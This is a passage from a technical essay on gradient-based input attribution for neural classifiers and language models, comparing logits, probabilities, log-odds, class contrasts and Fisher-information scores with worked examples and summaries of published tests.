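∂ln p_c/∂x_i = (1/p_c) ∂p_c/∂x_i = ∂z_c/∂x_i − Σ_l p_l ∂z_l/∂x_i.

For one class at one data point, 1/p_c is the same for every input, so the probability and the log-probability rank the inputs identically. A third possibility is the log-odds, ln(p_c/(1 − p_c)), which compares a class with all the others together. Its derivative is ∂p_c/∂x_i divided by p_c(1 − p_c), and this too is the same factor for every input. The derivatives for inputs A, B and C are:

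| Quantity | A, class 1 | B, class 1 | C, class 1 | A, class 3 | B, class 3 | C, class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Probability | 0.09 | −0.036 | 0 | −0.009 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Log-probability | 0.1 | −0.04 | 0 | −0.9 | 3.96 | 0 |
| Log-odds | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.91 | 4 | 0 |

In the last three rows, A is 2.5 times as important as B for class 1, and B is 4.4 times as important as A for class 3. Raising B makes class 1 less probable without changing its logit.

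The three quantities do differ when we compare classes or average over data points. With two classes and a logit difference that rises at a rate of 1, the derivatives for class 1 are:

| Probability of class 1 | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1 |

The log-probability remains sensitive when the class is improbable, but it saturates when the network is confident in the class, which is the prediction people most often want to explain. The log-odds has the advantage claimed for logits, since it doesn't saturate at either end, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it. Its drawback is that it weights all data points equally, however improbable the class. Doubling the odds of a disease from one in a billion to two in a billion counts as much as doubling them from one in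 ten to two in ten. The log-probability has the same drawback when the class is improbable, so the probability may be the more sensible choice for an average over a dataset in which most examples have nothing to do with the class.

Statisticians have used the log-odds version for decades, calling the derivatives generalized weights. Intrator and Intrator, who wrote the simulation study *Interpreting neural-network results* (2001), proposed them for networks with one sigmoid output, as a counterpart to the coefficients of logistic regression. A plot shows an input's generalized weight at every data point. In *Neural networks*, a guide for clinical researchers, Zhang explains that values near zero at every point mean the input has no effect, and that a large variance means its effect is nonlinear.

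Probability derivatives can still be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a small, rapid ripple to the loss, such as 0.001 × sin(10,000x), changes its value by at most 0.001 but its derivative by up to 10. Unlike a common shift, which leaves the predictions unchanged, the ripple alters them slightly, and the derivative correctly describes how they respond to a minute change in x.

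### Lerma and Lucas's recommendation

Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but suggest that methods prone to saturation, such as Grad-CAM, may do better with logits. They recommend probabilities for methods such as Integrated Gradients, which combine derivatives along a path from a baseline input to the actual one and are less prone to saturation. Part of the appeal of Integrated Gradients is that it gives the same scores to any two networks that make the same predictions, but it loses this property with logits.

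They also suggest exploring the log-probability, but report only preliminary tests, illustrated with one photograph. With few exceptions, the results looked the same as those for probabilities. For the photograph, the difference was barely visible with Grad-CAM but noticeable with RSI Grad-CAM, which combines derivatives from a series of inputs. The factor 1/p_c accounts for this. At a single input, it rescales the map without changing its pattern, but p_c varies along a series of inputs, so using log-probabilities weights the steps differently from using probabilities.

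A larger comparison suggests the opposite. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that Grad-CAM-family methods tended to perform better with probabilities, and methods that integrate derivatives tended to perform better with logits. For plain derivatives, neither was consistently better. The recommendation about which quantity each method should use is therefore weakly supported, but the argument about common shifts is algebraic and doesn't depend on these tests.

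### Contrasts between classes

Subtracting one class's logit from another's also removes the common part, because any function added to both cancels. The derivative of z_c − z_r measures how an input shifts the balance between class c and a rival class r, and it doesn't saturate either.

Wang and Wang support the subtraction with the two-class case, where a network can have either one sigmoid output or two softmax outputs. They prove that, in a linear model, the difference between the two softmax weights behaves like the single sigmoid weight during training. Explaining only one of the two logits would give a different result from explaining the equivalent sigmoid network.

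In the small network, the contrasts are:

| Contrast | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 minus class 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Class 1 minus class 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Class 2 minus class 3 | 1 | −1 |

Only x_2 affects the choice between classes 1 and 2, but both inputs matter equally for the choice between classes 1 and 3, so a single row of scores for class 1 cannot represent both comparisons.

With more than two classes, a user who doesn't want to choose a single rival class for comparison needs to use some average over the classes. Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the mean contribution to all classes from the contribution to each class. Centring derivatives in the same way changes A's logit derivatives from 1, 0 and 0 to 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. B's become −4/3, −4/3 and 8/3, and C's all become zero. The absolute values then sum to 4/3 for A, 16/3 for B and 0 for C.

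Centring solves the problem with C, but it gives every class equal weight, however improbable. For class 1, B now scores −1.33 and A only 0.67, because B raises a class with a probability of 1%. In the bird classifier, the beak input would keep a centred score of 0.99 for both plausible species, since the other 198 classes dominate the mean.

The log-probability weights the classes by how plausible they are. Because the probabilities sum to one, its derivative equals

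Σ_l p_l (∂z_c/∂x_i − ∂z_l/∂x_i),

which is the average contrast between class c and every class, weighted by probability. The average includes class c itself, whose contrast is always zero. When p_c is close to 1, that zero takes nearly all the weight, which is why the log-probability saturates. Leaving class c out and rescaling the other weights to sum to one gives

∂z_c/∂x_i − Σ_{l≠c} [p_l/(1 − p_c)] ∂z_l/∂x_i.

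Wang and Wang call this the weighted contrast. It equals the derivative of the log-odds, so it extends generalized weights to any number of classes. They show that it is proportional to the derivative of the probability, so one backward pass is enough. When p_c is so close to 1 that dividing by 1 − p_c becomes inaccurate, differentiating z_c − ln Σ_{l≠c} e^(z_l) directly is safer.

### Tests of class contrasts

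Wang and Wang compared four scores for a class: the derivatives of its logit, the contrast with the mean of the other classes, the contrast with the strongest rival, and the weighted contrast. They tested each score on nine image networks and 50,000 photographs by changing every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction the score indicated. The weighted contrast increased the class's probability and the networks' accuracy most. Raising the logit more did not reliably raise the probability or the accuracy.

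They also tested Grad-CAM and a similar method on birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars, using photographs for which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the regions that counted for a class, or only those that counted against it, and blurred the rest. The next table gives the average share of the second class in the combined probability of the top two, for Grad-CAM on the birds:

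| Version of Grad-CAM | Whole image | Only regions for the class | Only regions against the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

With logits, the regions marked as evidence against the second class raised its share as much as the regions marked as evidence for it. The logit maps apparently showed where the bird was but not which features distinguished the species. Wang and Wang accept that logit maps are better at locating an object, and recommend choosing between logit and softmax maps according to the purpose of the explanation.

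Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the main experiments and obtained similar numbers, although their heatmaps had much larger negative areas. They object that in the original tests every score is evaluated by its effect on the probability, which favors a score that is the derivative of the probability. This criticism is fair, especially of the first test. The second test is harder to dismiss, because someone who asks why a photograph shows one species rather than another wants to know their relative probability.

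Their more important finding is that the weighted contrast makes little difference when the prediction is confident. For images whose second class had a probability below 0.1, the top class had an average probability of 0.985. Keeping only the regions that supported the top class gave 0.981 with the logit and 0.979 with the weighted contrast. When no other class is likely, the weighted average covers many unlike classes whose derivatives largely cancel, so the contrast map is nearly the same as the ordinary logit map. Contrasts therefore help mostly with uncertain predictions and with mistakes, where the user can compare the wrong class with the right one.

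Both teams found that the contrast with the mean gave nearly the same maps as the logit alone, as expected from the argument about the weights' totals. The contrast with the strongest rival produced exactly opposite maps for the top two classes and left out the third. This contrast's score can also jump when a small change in the input makes a different class the strongest rival. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026), a paper on language models, avoids this by choosing both the answer and its rival before making any change.

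### A thousand classes or a large vocabulary

Separate scores become unwieldy as the number of classes grows. A network with 1,000 classes has 1,000 rows and 499,500 pairs of classes. We can compute the map for each pair by subtracting one row from another, without extra backward passes, but nobody can read that many maps. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.25 billion pairs for each token it produces.

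The size of the vocabulary is also the best argument for contrasts. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) argues that choosing the next word involves many decisions at once, such as its part of speech, tense and meaning, and that a score for the chosen word mixes the evidence for all of them. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". An ordinary map mostly highlights "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing". Contrasting "barking" with "crying" highlights "dog", and contrasting it with "walking" highlights "stop".

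They tested this on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, where they could specify which word ought to matter. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" determines the plural "themselves". Contrasts ranked such words higher than ordinary scores did, and the ordinary scores sometimes did no better than random numbers.

The practical benefit for people was smaller. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had given a higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with derivatives multiplied by the input, and 65.6% with the contrasted version. When GPT-2 had given the wrong word a higher probability, they were right only 52.3% of the time with the contrasted version, little better than chance.

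To summarise many contrasts, Yin and Neubig compared common target words with 10,000 alternatives each and grouped the alternatives whose maps were similar. For the target "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". Grouping reduces 10,000 maps to a few dozen groups, which a person can read, but the groups describe a model's general behaviour and don't explain a particular prediction.

Explaining a particular prediction requires a suitable alternative to compare it with, and often there isn't one. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures of small language models on tests of instruction-following, mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks. They looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led the model back to a correct response, then used LRP to trace the difference between the two logits to the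 prompt. They required a logit difference above 1, which means the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the right one.

Tan and colleagues found usable pairs for only about a fifth of the failures, from 17% for multi-step tasks to 41% for mathematics. The maps for those pairs usually revealed a plausible cause, except in mathematics. For example, when a model used a comma despite being told not to, the word "commas" in the prompt had not counted against the comma. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained even after they traced the difference through the model's layers.

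The choice of rival class can also be straightforward. In speech translation, for example, grammar may leave only two possible forms of a word. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) compares the feminine "curiosa" with the masculine form as translations of "curious", to find which parts of a recording made one form more likely relative to the other.

Scoring each class separately doesn't help someone decide which inputs to discard, since an input that is useless for one class may be essential for another. Keeping every input that ranks highly for any class is close to scoring each input by its largest derivative across the classes, which combines the outputs again.

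## Measuring the change in the whole predicted distribution

We can treat a classifier as having one output, the predicted distribution over its classes. There are then no separate outputs to combine, and an input is important if a small change in it changes the predicted distribution a lot. We still have to choose how to measure the change in the distribution. Half the sum of the absolute derivatives of the class probabilities measures it by total variation distance, which depends only on how much probability moves. KL divergence, a standard measure in statistics and machine learning, also depends on how probable each class was before the change.

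### KL divergence and its first derivative

The KL divergence between an original distribution p and a new one q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k/q_k).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average extra cross-entropy loss from predicting q instead of p when the classes occur with probabilities p. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With two classes, moving from 1% and 99% to 2% and 98% gives a divergence of 0.0031, while moving from 50% each to 51% and 49% gives 0.0002. The total variation distance is 0.01 in both cases. The divergence also depends on the direction of the change, so moving from 2% and 98% back to 1% and 99% gives 0.0039.

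The obvious way to score input i would be to differentiate the divergence between the original prediction and the prediction after a change in that input. At the original data point, this derivative is

−Σ_k p_k × (∂p_k/∂x_i)/p_k = −Σ_k ∂p_k/∂x_i = 0,

because the probabilities sum to one. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, give the geometric reason. The divergence has its minimum, zero, where nothing has changed, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. A backward pass from the divergence therefore gives zero for every input, whatever the network has learned, and any difference between inputs has to come from the second-order term.

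### The second-order term

Suppose that a small change δ in the inputs changes logit k by Δ_k. Substituting the softmax into the definition gives an exact expression for the divergence:

KL = ln(Σ_k p_k e^(Δ_k)) − Σ_k p_k Δ_k.

For small changes, e^Δ is about 1 + Δ + ½Δ², and ln(1 + u) is about u − ½u². The first term then becomes

Σ_k p_k Δ_k + ½Σ_k p_k Δ_k² − ½(Σ_k p_k Δ_k)².

Subtracting Σ_k p_k Δ_k leaves half the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), a paper on changing a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its internal state, has the same result.

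To first order, the logit changes are Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the logits. Writing their variance as a matrix product gives

KL ≈ ½δᵀFδ, with F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

F is the input Fisher information, a matrix with one row and column per input. The matrix in the middle holds the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the logits. Curvature in the network doesn't enter F, because any second-order change in the logits appears in both terms of the exact expression and cancels. The network's first derivatives are therefore enough to give the second-order behaviour of the divergence exactly, as Liu and colleagues show.

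In the small example network, the logits change at rates of 1, −1 and 0 as x_2 rises, and the variance of these rates is 0.702. Raising x_2 by 0.1 should therefore give a divergence of about ½ × 0.702 × 0.1² = 0.0035, and the actual value is 0.0034. Raising it by 0.2 gives 0.0133, almost four times as much.

The divergence is asymmetric, but the order of the two distributions doesn't matter at this scale. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) notes that both directions have the same second-order form.

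The approximation can hold well beyond very small changes, at least inside language models. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, applied the same formula to hidden activations of four models. They moved the activations in 64 random directions at 14 strengths, from 0.3 to 128, and found that the predicted divergence closely tracked the observed one. But random directions are an easy case because they mostly have little effect on the output. The test also doesn't cover changes to the inputs.

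### Three ways to write the score

If only input i changes, by an amount d, the divergence is about ½F_ii d². The diagonal entry F_ii can therefore serve as an importance score, here called the Fisher score. It has three equivalent forms:

F_ii = Σ_k p_k (∂ln p_k/∂x_i)²

F_ii = Σ_k (∂p_k/∂x_i)²/p_k

F_ii = Σ_k p_k (∂z_k/∂x_i − m_i)², where m_i = Σ_l p_l ∂z_l/∂x_i.

The first and second expressions are equal because ∂ln p_k/∂x_i is ∂p_k/∂x_i divided by p_k. The third follows because the derivative of a log-probability is the logit's derivative minus the weighted mean of the logit derivatives. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) also uses this step to derive F. The third expression shows that the score is the variance of the logit derivatives. Ruck's sum is their average absolute distance from the same mean, so the two scores differ only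 in whether we square the distances.

The squaring can reverse a ranking. The table gives both scores for the inputs from earlier examples. Inputs A, B and C come from the classifier with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Inputs D and E come from the two-class example in which E affects a confident prediction.

| Input | Sum of absolute derivatives | Fisher score | Square root of Fisher score |
|---|---|---|---|
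| A | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.300 |
| B | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.398 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| E | 0.198 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| x_1 | 0.241 | 0.121 | 0.347 |
| x_2 | 0.758 | 0.702 | 0.838 |

For A, the logit derivatives are 1, 0 and 0, and their variance is 0.90 × 0.10 × 1² = 0.09. For B, they are 0, 0 and 4, so their variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 4² = 0.158. B ranks above A, and E above D, the reverse of the summed ranking. C raises all three logits at the same rate, so the variance of its derivatives is zero, as it should be for an input that can't affect any probability.

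The exact divergences support the new order, with B above A, for small changes in the inputs but not always for large ones. Raising each input by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.00044 for A and 0.00091 for B, and lowering each by 0.1 also gives the larger value for B. For changes of a whole unit, the order depends on the direction. Raising each input by 1 gives 0.035 for A and 0.389 for B, but lowering each by 1 gives 0.059 for A and 0.030 for B. The Fisher scores predict 0.045 for A and 0.079 for B in both directions.

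Like Ruck's sum, the Fisher score doesn't change when we split a class arbitrarily. Suppose the class "dog" has probability 0.5 and a derivative of 0.10, so it contributes 0.10²/0.5 = 0.02. If we split it into two equally probable breeds that the input doesn't help to tell apart, each contributes 0.05²/0.25 = 0.01, and the total is still 0.02. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) cites a stronger theorem, that the Fisher metric is, apart from its overall scale, the only smoothly varying quadratic measure of local distance that such splits leave unchanged. This is a good reason to prefer it to other quadratic measures, such as the plain sum of squared probability derivatives, but not to Ruck's sum, which isn't quadratic.

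The same approach works for regression if we treat the network's outputs as the means of a normal distribution with a fixed error covariance N. The divergence is then half the squared change in the outputs, measured relative to N, and the score for an input with derivatives a is aᵀN⁻¹a. This resembles the earlier covariance score for regression outputs, but it uses the covariance of the prediction errors instead of that of the outputs, so a change in the outputs counts for more when it is large compared with the usual error.

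### The sum never exceeds the square root of the Fisher score

The Fisher score has the square of the sum's units, so its square root is the fairer comparison. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (Σ_k a_k b_k)² is at most (Σ_k a_k²)(Σ_k b_k²). Setting a_k = √p_k and b_k = |∂p_k/∂x_i|/√p_k gives

(Σ_k |∂p_k/∂x_i|)² ≤ (Σ_k p_k) × Σ_k (∂p_k/∂x_i)²/p_k = F_ii,

because the probabilities sum to one. Ruck's sum is therefore never greater than √F_ii. The two are equal only when all the log-probabilities change at the same absolute rate, as they do for D, where both are 0.5.

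An input with a high sum must therefore also have a high Fisher score, but an input such as E can have a high Fisher score and a low sum. With two classes, the sum divided by √F_ii is 2√(p_1p_2) for every input. This ratio is 1 when both classes have probability 0.5 and 0.2 when one has probability 0.99. At any single data point of a two-class problem, the two scores therefore rank the inputs identically. They rank D and E differently only because these inputs act on different data points.

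### Real labels and labels drawn from the predictions

The Fisher score also has a simple relation to the loss gradient. If the label is class c, the loss is −ln p_c, and the squared loss gradient for input i is (∂ln p_c/∂x_i)². If we draw the label from the network's own predicted probabilities, class c comes up with probability p_c, and the average squared gradient is

Σ_c p_c (∂ln p_c/∂x_i)² = F_ii.

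*The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) computes F by differentiating the loss once for every possible label and weighting the results by the predicted probabilities.

Song and Li's squared score averages over the real labels instead, so it can differ greatly from the Fisher score. At E's data point, the squared gradient is 0.01 for class 1 and 98 for class 2. If 1% of the examples with these input values belong to class 2, as predicted, the average is 0.99, the same as the Fisher score. If only 0.1% do, it falls to 0.11, and if 5% do, it rises to 4.9. The average with real labels therefore partly measures how wrong the predicted probabilities are.

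The gap is widest for examples the network has learned to classify confidently. With two classes and a correct label, the squared loss gradient is (1 − p_c)/p_c times the Fisher score. When p_c is 0.99, this ratio is about a hundredth.

Drawing labels can also save computation. For images with 1,000 possible classes, Zhao and colleagues drew about 200 labels per image instead of using all 1,000. The time to find the direction in which a small change moves the prediction most fell from 48 seconds to 3. They saw no loss of effectiveness, but they were trying to fool the classifier, which requires one good direction and not an accurate score for each pixel. As with the unsquared gradient, the estimate can be poor when the prediction is confident. If class 2 is never drawn at E's data point, the estimate is 0.01 instead of 0.99.

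### Tests on medical images

Computing the Fisher scores takes at most K backward passes, one for each log-probability. The full Fisher matrix, however, has 4.3 billion entries for an image of 256 × 256 pixels. In *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, Sengupta and Anastasio (2026) look for the matrix's eigenvectors and eigenvalues without building the matrix itself. The eigenvectors are the combinations of pixel changes that affect the prediction independently, and the eigenvalues measure how strong each effect is.

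The matrix M has one row per pixel and one column for each of the K classes. Column k contains the derivatives of ln p_k, multiplied by √p_k, so the Fisher information matrix is F = MMᵀ. The matrix MᵀM is only K by K and has the same non-zero eigenvalues as F. If v is an eigenvector of MᵀM with non-zero eigenvalue λ, then MMᵀ(Mv) = M(MᵀMv) = λMv, so Mv is an eigenvector of F. With three classes, these eigenvalues and eigenvectors can be found from a 3 by 3 matrix.

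F has at most K − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, since the probabilities have only K − 1 independent ways to change. With two classes there is just one, and F becomes

F = p_1p_2 ∇s∇sᵀ,

where s is the logit difference and ∇s the list of its input derivatives. To second order, a combination of pixel changes that leaves the logit difference alone has no effect on the prediction.

Sengupta and Anastasio use the leading eigenvectors to split an image into two parts that add up to the original. The sensitive part is the image's projection onto those eigenvectors, and the insensitive part is the remainder. They tested the method on three tasks, with two standard image networks (VGG16 and ResNet18) and ten training runs of each:

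| Task | Classes | Image size | Training images | Test images | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 3 | 256 × 256 | 6,000 | 300 | 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays, enlarged heart | 2 | 1024 × 1024 | 1,600 | 140 | 0.77–0.80 |
| Brain scans with an artificial signal | 2 | 256 × 256 | 8,904 | 1,113 | 0.97 |

The main test compared two ways of replacing 1%, 2% or 3% of the pixels with random noise. The first replaced the pixels with the largest values in the sensitive part, and the second replaced those with the smallest values in the insensitive part. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) after the second replacement was then divided by the F1 score after the first. A higher ratio means that the supposedly important pixels mattered more. The Fisher method had the highest ratio on every task and with every network, ahead of Grad-CAM, four related methods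 and DeepSHAP.

These results are evidence for input derivatives in general over the coarser maps of Grad-CAM and its relatives, more than for the Fisher score in particular. In the two-class tasks, the sensitive part is a multiple of ∇s, so it is largest at the pixels where the logit difference has the largest derivatives. Ruck's sum and the loss gradient would have selected the same pixels. Only the retinal task, with three classes, could have distinguished the methods, but Sengupta and Anastasio didn't include a plain derivative score in the comparison.

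Some of the Fisher method's advantage could also come from how Sengupta and Anastasio chose the unimportant pixels. For the other methods, they took the lowest-ranked pixels from the same map as the highest-ranked ones. For the Fisher method, they took the pixels with the smallest values in the insensitive part of the image, which is what remains after one direction is removed. Removing one direction from an image with a million pixels usually changes it very little, so these pixels were already close to zero in the original image and may be dark background.

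Sengupta and Anastasio's second test changed every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raised the loss, and compared the maps from before and after. The sensitive part changed most, with a correlation close to zero for the X-rays and retinal scans. They caution that this isn't by itself evidence of a faithful explanation, and an unstable map would give the same result. The clearest success was on the brain scans, where the sensitive part of a small three-layer network was concentrated around the known position of the artificial signal.

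### Fisher Scope

A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so running one backward pass for each is impractical. Fisher Scope, one of the methods in *Jacobian Scopes*, needs only one pass to score every token in a prompt by its effect on the distribution of the next token. Liu and colleagues recommend it for tasks such as translation, where several continuations are equally good and there is no obvious single word to explain. When a model translated a difficult phrase from Dante, its leading candidates for the next word each belonged to a different phrasing.

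The method relies on the last step of a language model being linear. The logits are z = Wy, where y is the final hidden state, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and W is a fixed weight matrix. The Fisher information with respect to y is Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, which we can calculate from W and the predicted probabilities p without a backward pass. Its leading eigenvector u is the direction in which a small change in y moves the distribution most. Fisher Scope then holds u fixed and differentiates the single number uᵀy with respect to the embedding vectors of all the prompt's tokens. Each token's score is the length of its vector of derivatives.

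A full calculation would repeat the backward pass for every eigenvector, square the length of each resulting gradient, weight it by the eigenvalue and add up the results. This total is proportional to the average KL divergence that a small random change in the token's embedding would cause. Fisher Scope keeps only the first term. On 1,000 passages of text, the leading eigenvalue made up about 37% of the sum of the eigenvalues for the hidden state of LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small language model. The first ten made up about 65%, and the share approached 100% only beyond about 1,000 eigenvalues.

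Keeping a single direction can lose much more of a particular input's score than such averages suggest. In the small worked network, with hidden state (h_1, h_2), the leading eigenvector is (0.77, −0.64) and accounts for 86% of the total. Raising x_2 increases h_1 and reduces h_2, which moves the hidden state almost along this eigenvector, so 99.9% of the Fisher score of x_2 is retained. Raising x_1 increases h_1 and h_2 equally, which moves the hidden state almost at right angles to the eigenvector, so only 5% of the score of x_1 remains. Fisher Scope would rate x_2 about 10.5 times as important as x_1, while the square roots of their full Fisher scores differ by a factor of 2.4.

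Liu and colleagues found that using up to 256 directions improved their benchmark results only slightly, so this loss may rarely matter for picking out the top few tokens. It matters more when judging whether a low-scoring token can be ignored. Random signs avoid the loss with a similar amount of computation. We multiply each log-probability by √p_k, held constant, and by +1 or −1 at random, add the results and run one backward pass. Averaged over the random signs, the squared derivative for input i equals F_ii, by the same argument as for the sum of squares. A single pass gives a noisy estimate but doesn't systematically leave out any direction.

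### Earlier uses of the input Fisher information

Liu and colleagues write that, as far as they know, earlier gradient-based methods all explain a single number, such as one class's logit, and that theirs are the first to attribute the full distribution. This may be true of scoring the tokens in a language model's prompt, but it is wrong as a general claim. In 1990, Ruck's sum already combined the derivatives of every output, and researchers have used Fisher information to measure distances between inputs for at least 25 years.

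*Bankruptcy analysis with self-organizing maps in learning metrics* (Kaski, Sinkkonen and Peltonen, 2001) used it to compare companies' financial statements. Two similar statements counted as far apart if their estimated probabilities of bankruptcy differed greatly. In *The role of Fisher information in primary data space for neighbourhood mapping* (2011), Ruiz, Jarman and colleagues took the probabilities from a neural network with one sigmoid output, which gives the same rank-one matrix as Sengupta and Anastasio's two-class case. They describe the resulting distance as stretching the relevant inputs and compressing the less important ones, so they use F to express importance.

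Ruiz and colleagues tested Fisher distances by classifying artificial data according to the nearest examples. With 40 inputs and three neighbours, Fisher distances raised the accuracy from 51.6% to 94.2%, but with five inputs they lowered it from 87.4% to 73.6%. The researchers suggest that the network estimated the probabilities better when there were more inputs.

Later work applied F to deep classifiers, mostly to study their weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues used the leading eigenvector of F to construct misleading images. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for vulnerable areas of an image and replaced F with a small matrix that has one column per class. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) calls F the "data information matrix". *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (2019) is closer in purpose to input-importance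 scoring because it highlights important input components, but it uses Fisher information about the network's weights instead of its inputs.

Fisher Scope's new contribution is therefore narrower. It uses the final linear layer to reduce the calculation to one backward pass, and it applies the calculation to tokens.

### Rare classes and confident predictions

The second form of the Fisher score divides each squared derivative by p_k, so a very improbable class can dominate the total. For B, class 3 has a probability of 1% and contributes 99% of the score. This is useful if class 3 is a malignant tumour, but a nuisance if the class is irrelevant or the network's estimate of such a small probability is unreliable.

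The division still doesn't make every rare class important. If an input changes only the logit of class k, at a rate g, its score is p_k(1 − p_k)g², which shrinks as the class becomes rarer. To match A's score through a class with a probability of 0.0001, an input would need to change that class's logit at a rate of 30. Matching A's summed score would take a rate of 900.

A very large vocabulary may still hide an input's effect. When Liu and colleagues had a language model continue a series of numbers, Fisher Scope gave little weight to the early numbers. They suggest that these numbers affect only the probabilities of numerical tokens, and that including the rest of the vocabulary dilutes the effect. Fisher Scope's restriction to one direction could also hide it.

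If only one class matters, we can merge all the others before calculating the score. Martino and Tschiatschek do this in a faster version of their method, which uses F to choose a path through the input space. The Fisher score then reduces to

(∂p_c/∂x_i)²/(p_c(1 − p_c)).

For class 1, this score is 0.09 for input A and 0.014 for input B, and for class 3 it is 0.008 for A and 0.158 for B. At a single data point, the score for a class ranks the inputs in the same order as the derivative of that class's probability.

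Saturation also affects the Fisher score. *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning* (2023) describes the same quantity as large near a boundary between categories and small well inside a category. *Model-centric Data Manifold* (2021) reports that the total of the diagonal entries of a similar matrix falls rapidly as a network finishes training. With two classes, the Fisher score is p_1p_2g², where g is the slope of the logit difference, so it shrinks with the same factor p_1p_2 as the sum. E overtakes D only because squaring turns a slope ten times as steep into a factor of 100. E still needs a slope of just over 5 to outrank D, compared with just over 25 under the sum.

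For a whole dataset, the result depends on whether we average the Fisher scores or their square roots. In the earlier example with 95 confident data points (p_1 = 0.99) and five uncertain ones, the uncertain points contribute 57% of the average Fisher score but only 21% of the average square root. Taking square roots first is therefore better when a classifier is confident about most of its data, and it also keeps a few very steep slopes from dominating the average.

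### Signs, units and inputs that act together

Because the score is a square, it can't show whether an input raises or lowers the probability of a class. Zhao and colleagues had the same problem when constructing their misleading images, since a change and its opposite give the same second-order divergence. They tried one and reversed it if the loss didn't increase. To show the direction, an explanation can report the derivatives of the log-probabilities beside the score, which takes no extra computation because calculating the score already produces them.

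The score also depends on the units of the inputs, and more strongly than the sum does. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres divides its Fisher score by 10,000. Shu and Zhu propose a measure that doesn't depend on the units. For a single input x_i and a quantity of interest f, such as the loss, it is (∂f/∂x_i)²/F_ii, in which the units cancel. But in a two-class problem with the cross-entropy loss, this ratio is (1 − p_c)/p_c for every input that affects the prediction, so it can't rank them. Standardising the inputs is still more practical.

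A diagonal entry of F measures the effect of changing one input alone. Suppose that two inputs are copies of the same measurement, that both classes have probability 0.5, and that the logit difference has a derivative of 1 with respect to each copy. Each copy then has a Fisher score of 0.25, and raising either by 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.00125. Raising both by 0.1 gives 0.005, four times as much, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount gives zero. The off-diagonal entries of F capture these joint effects, which every score computed for one input at a time omits.

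Sengupta and Anastasio's eigenvectors include these joint effects, but each eigenvector is a pattern of changes across all the pixels and doesn't give each pixel its own score. For a group of inputs, we can use the largest eigenvalue of the group's block of F, which gives the greatest divergence that a small change of fixed total size within the group can cause. In the example, this eigenvalue is 0.5 for the two copies together, twice the score of either one.

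## Whether derivatives predict the effect of removing an input

Every score so far combines slopes at a data point, and a slope describes only small changes. People who ask which inputs matter often want to know what the prediction would have been without an input, which is a large change. Saturation can make the effect of removing an input very different from the effect predicted from its slope.

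In a two-class classifier whose logit difference is 12x_1 + x_2 − 6, the data point x_1 = 1, x_2 = 1 has a logit difference of 7 and a class 1 probability of 0.9991. Setting x_1 to zero lowers the logit difference to −5 and the probability to 0.0067, which changes the predicted class. Yet the derivative of the probability with respect to x_1 at the original point is only 12 × 0.9991 × 0.00091 = 0.011.

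The derivatives still rank these two inputs correctly, and differentiating the logit difference instead gives 12 and 1. Saturation inside the network does more damage. Suppose that x_1 acts only through a hidden value h = min(x_1, 1), that the logit difference is 12h + x_2 − 6, and that x_1 is now 2. The prediction is the same as before, and so is the effect of removing either input, but a small change in x_1 no longer does anything:

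| | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the logit difference | 0 | 1 |
| Derivative of the probability of class 1 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| Fall in that probability when the input is set to zero | 0.992 | 0.002 |

Ruck's sum, the loss gradient, the class contrasts and the Fisher score all give x_1 a score of zero here, because each combines the derivatives with respect to x_1, which are all zero.

### Saturation in an image classifier

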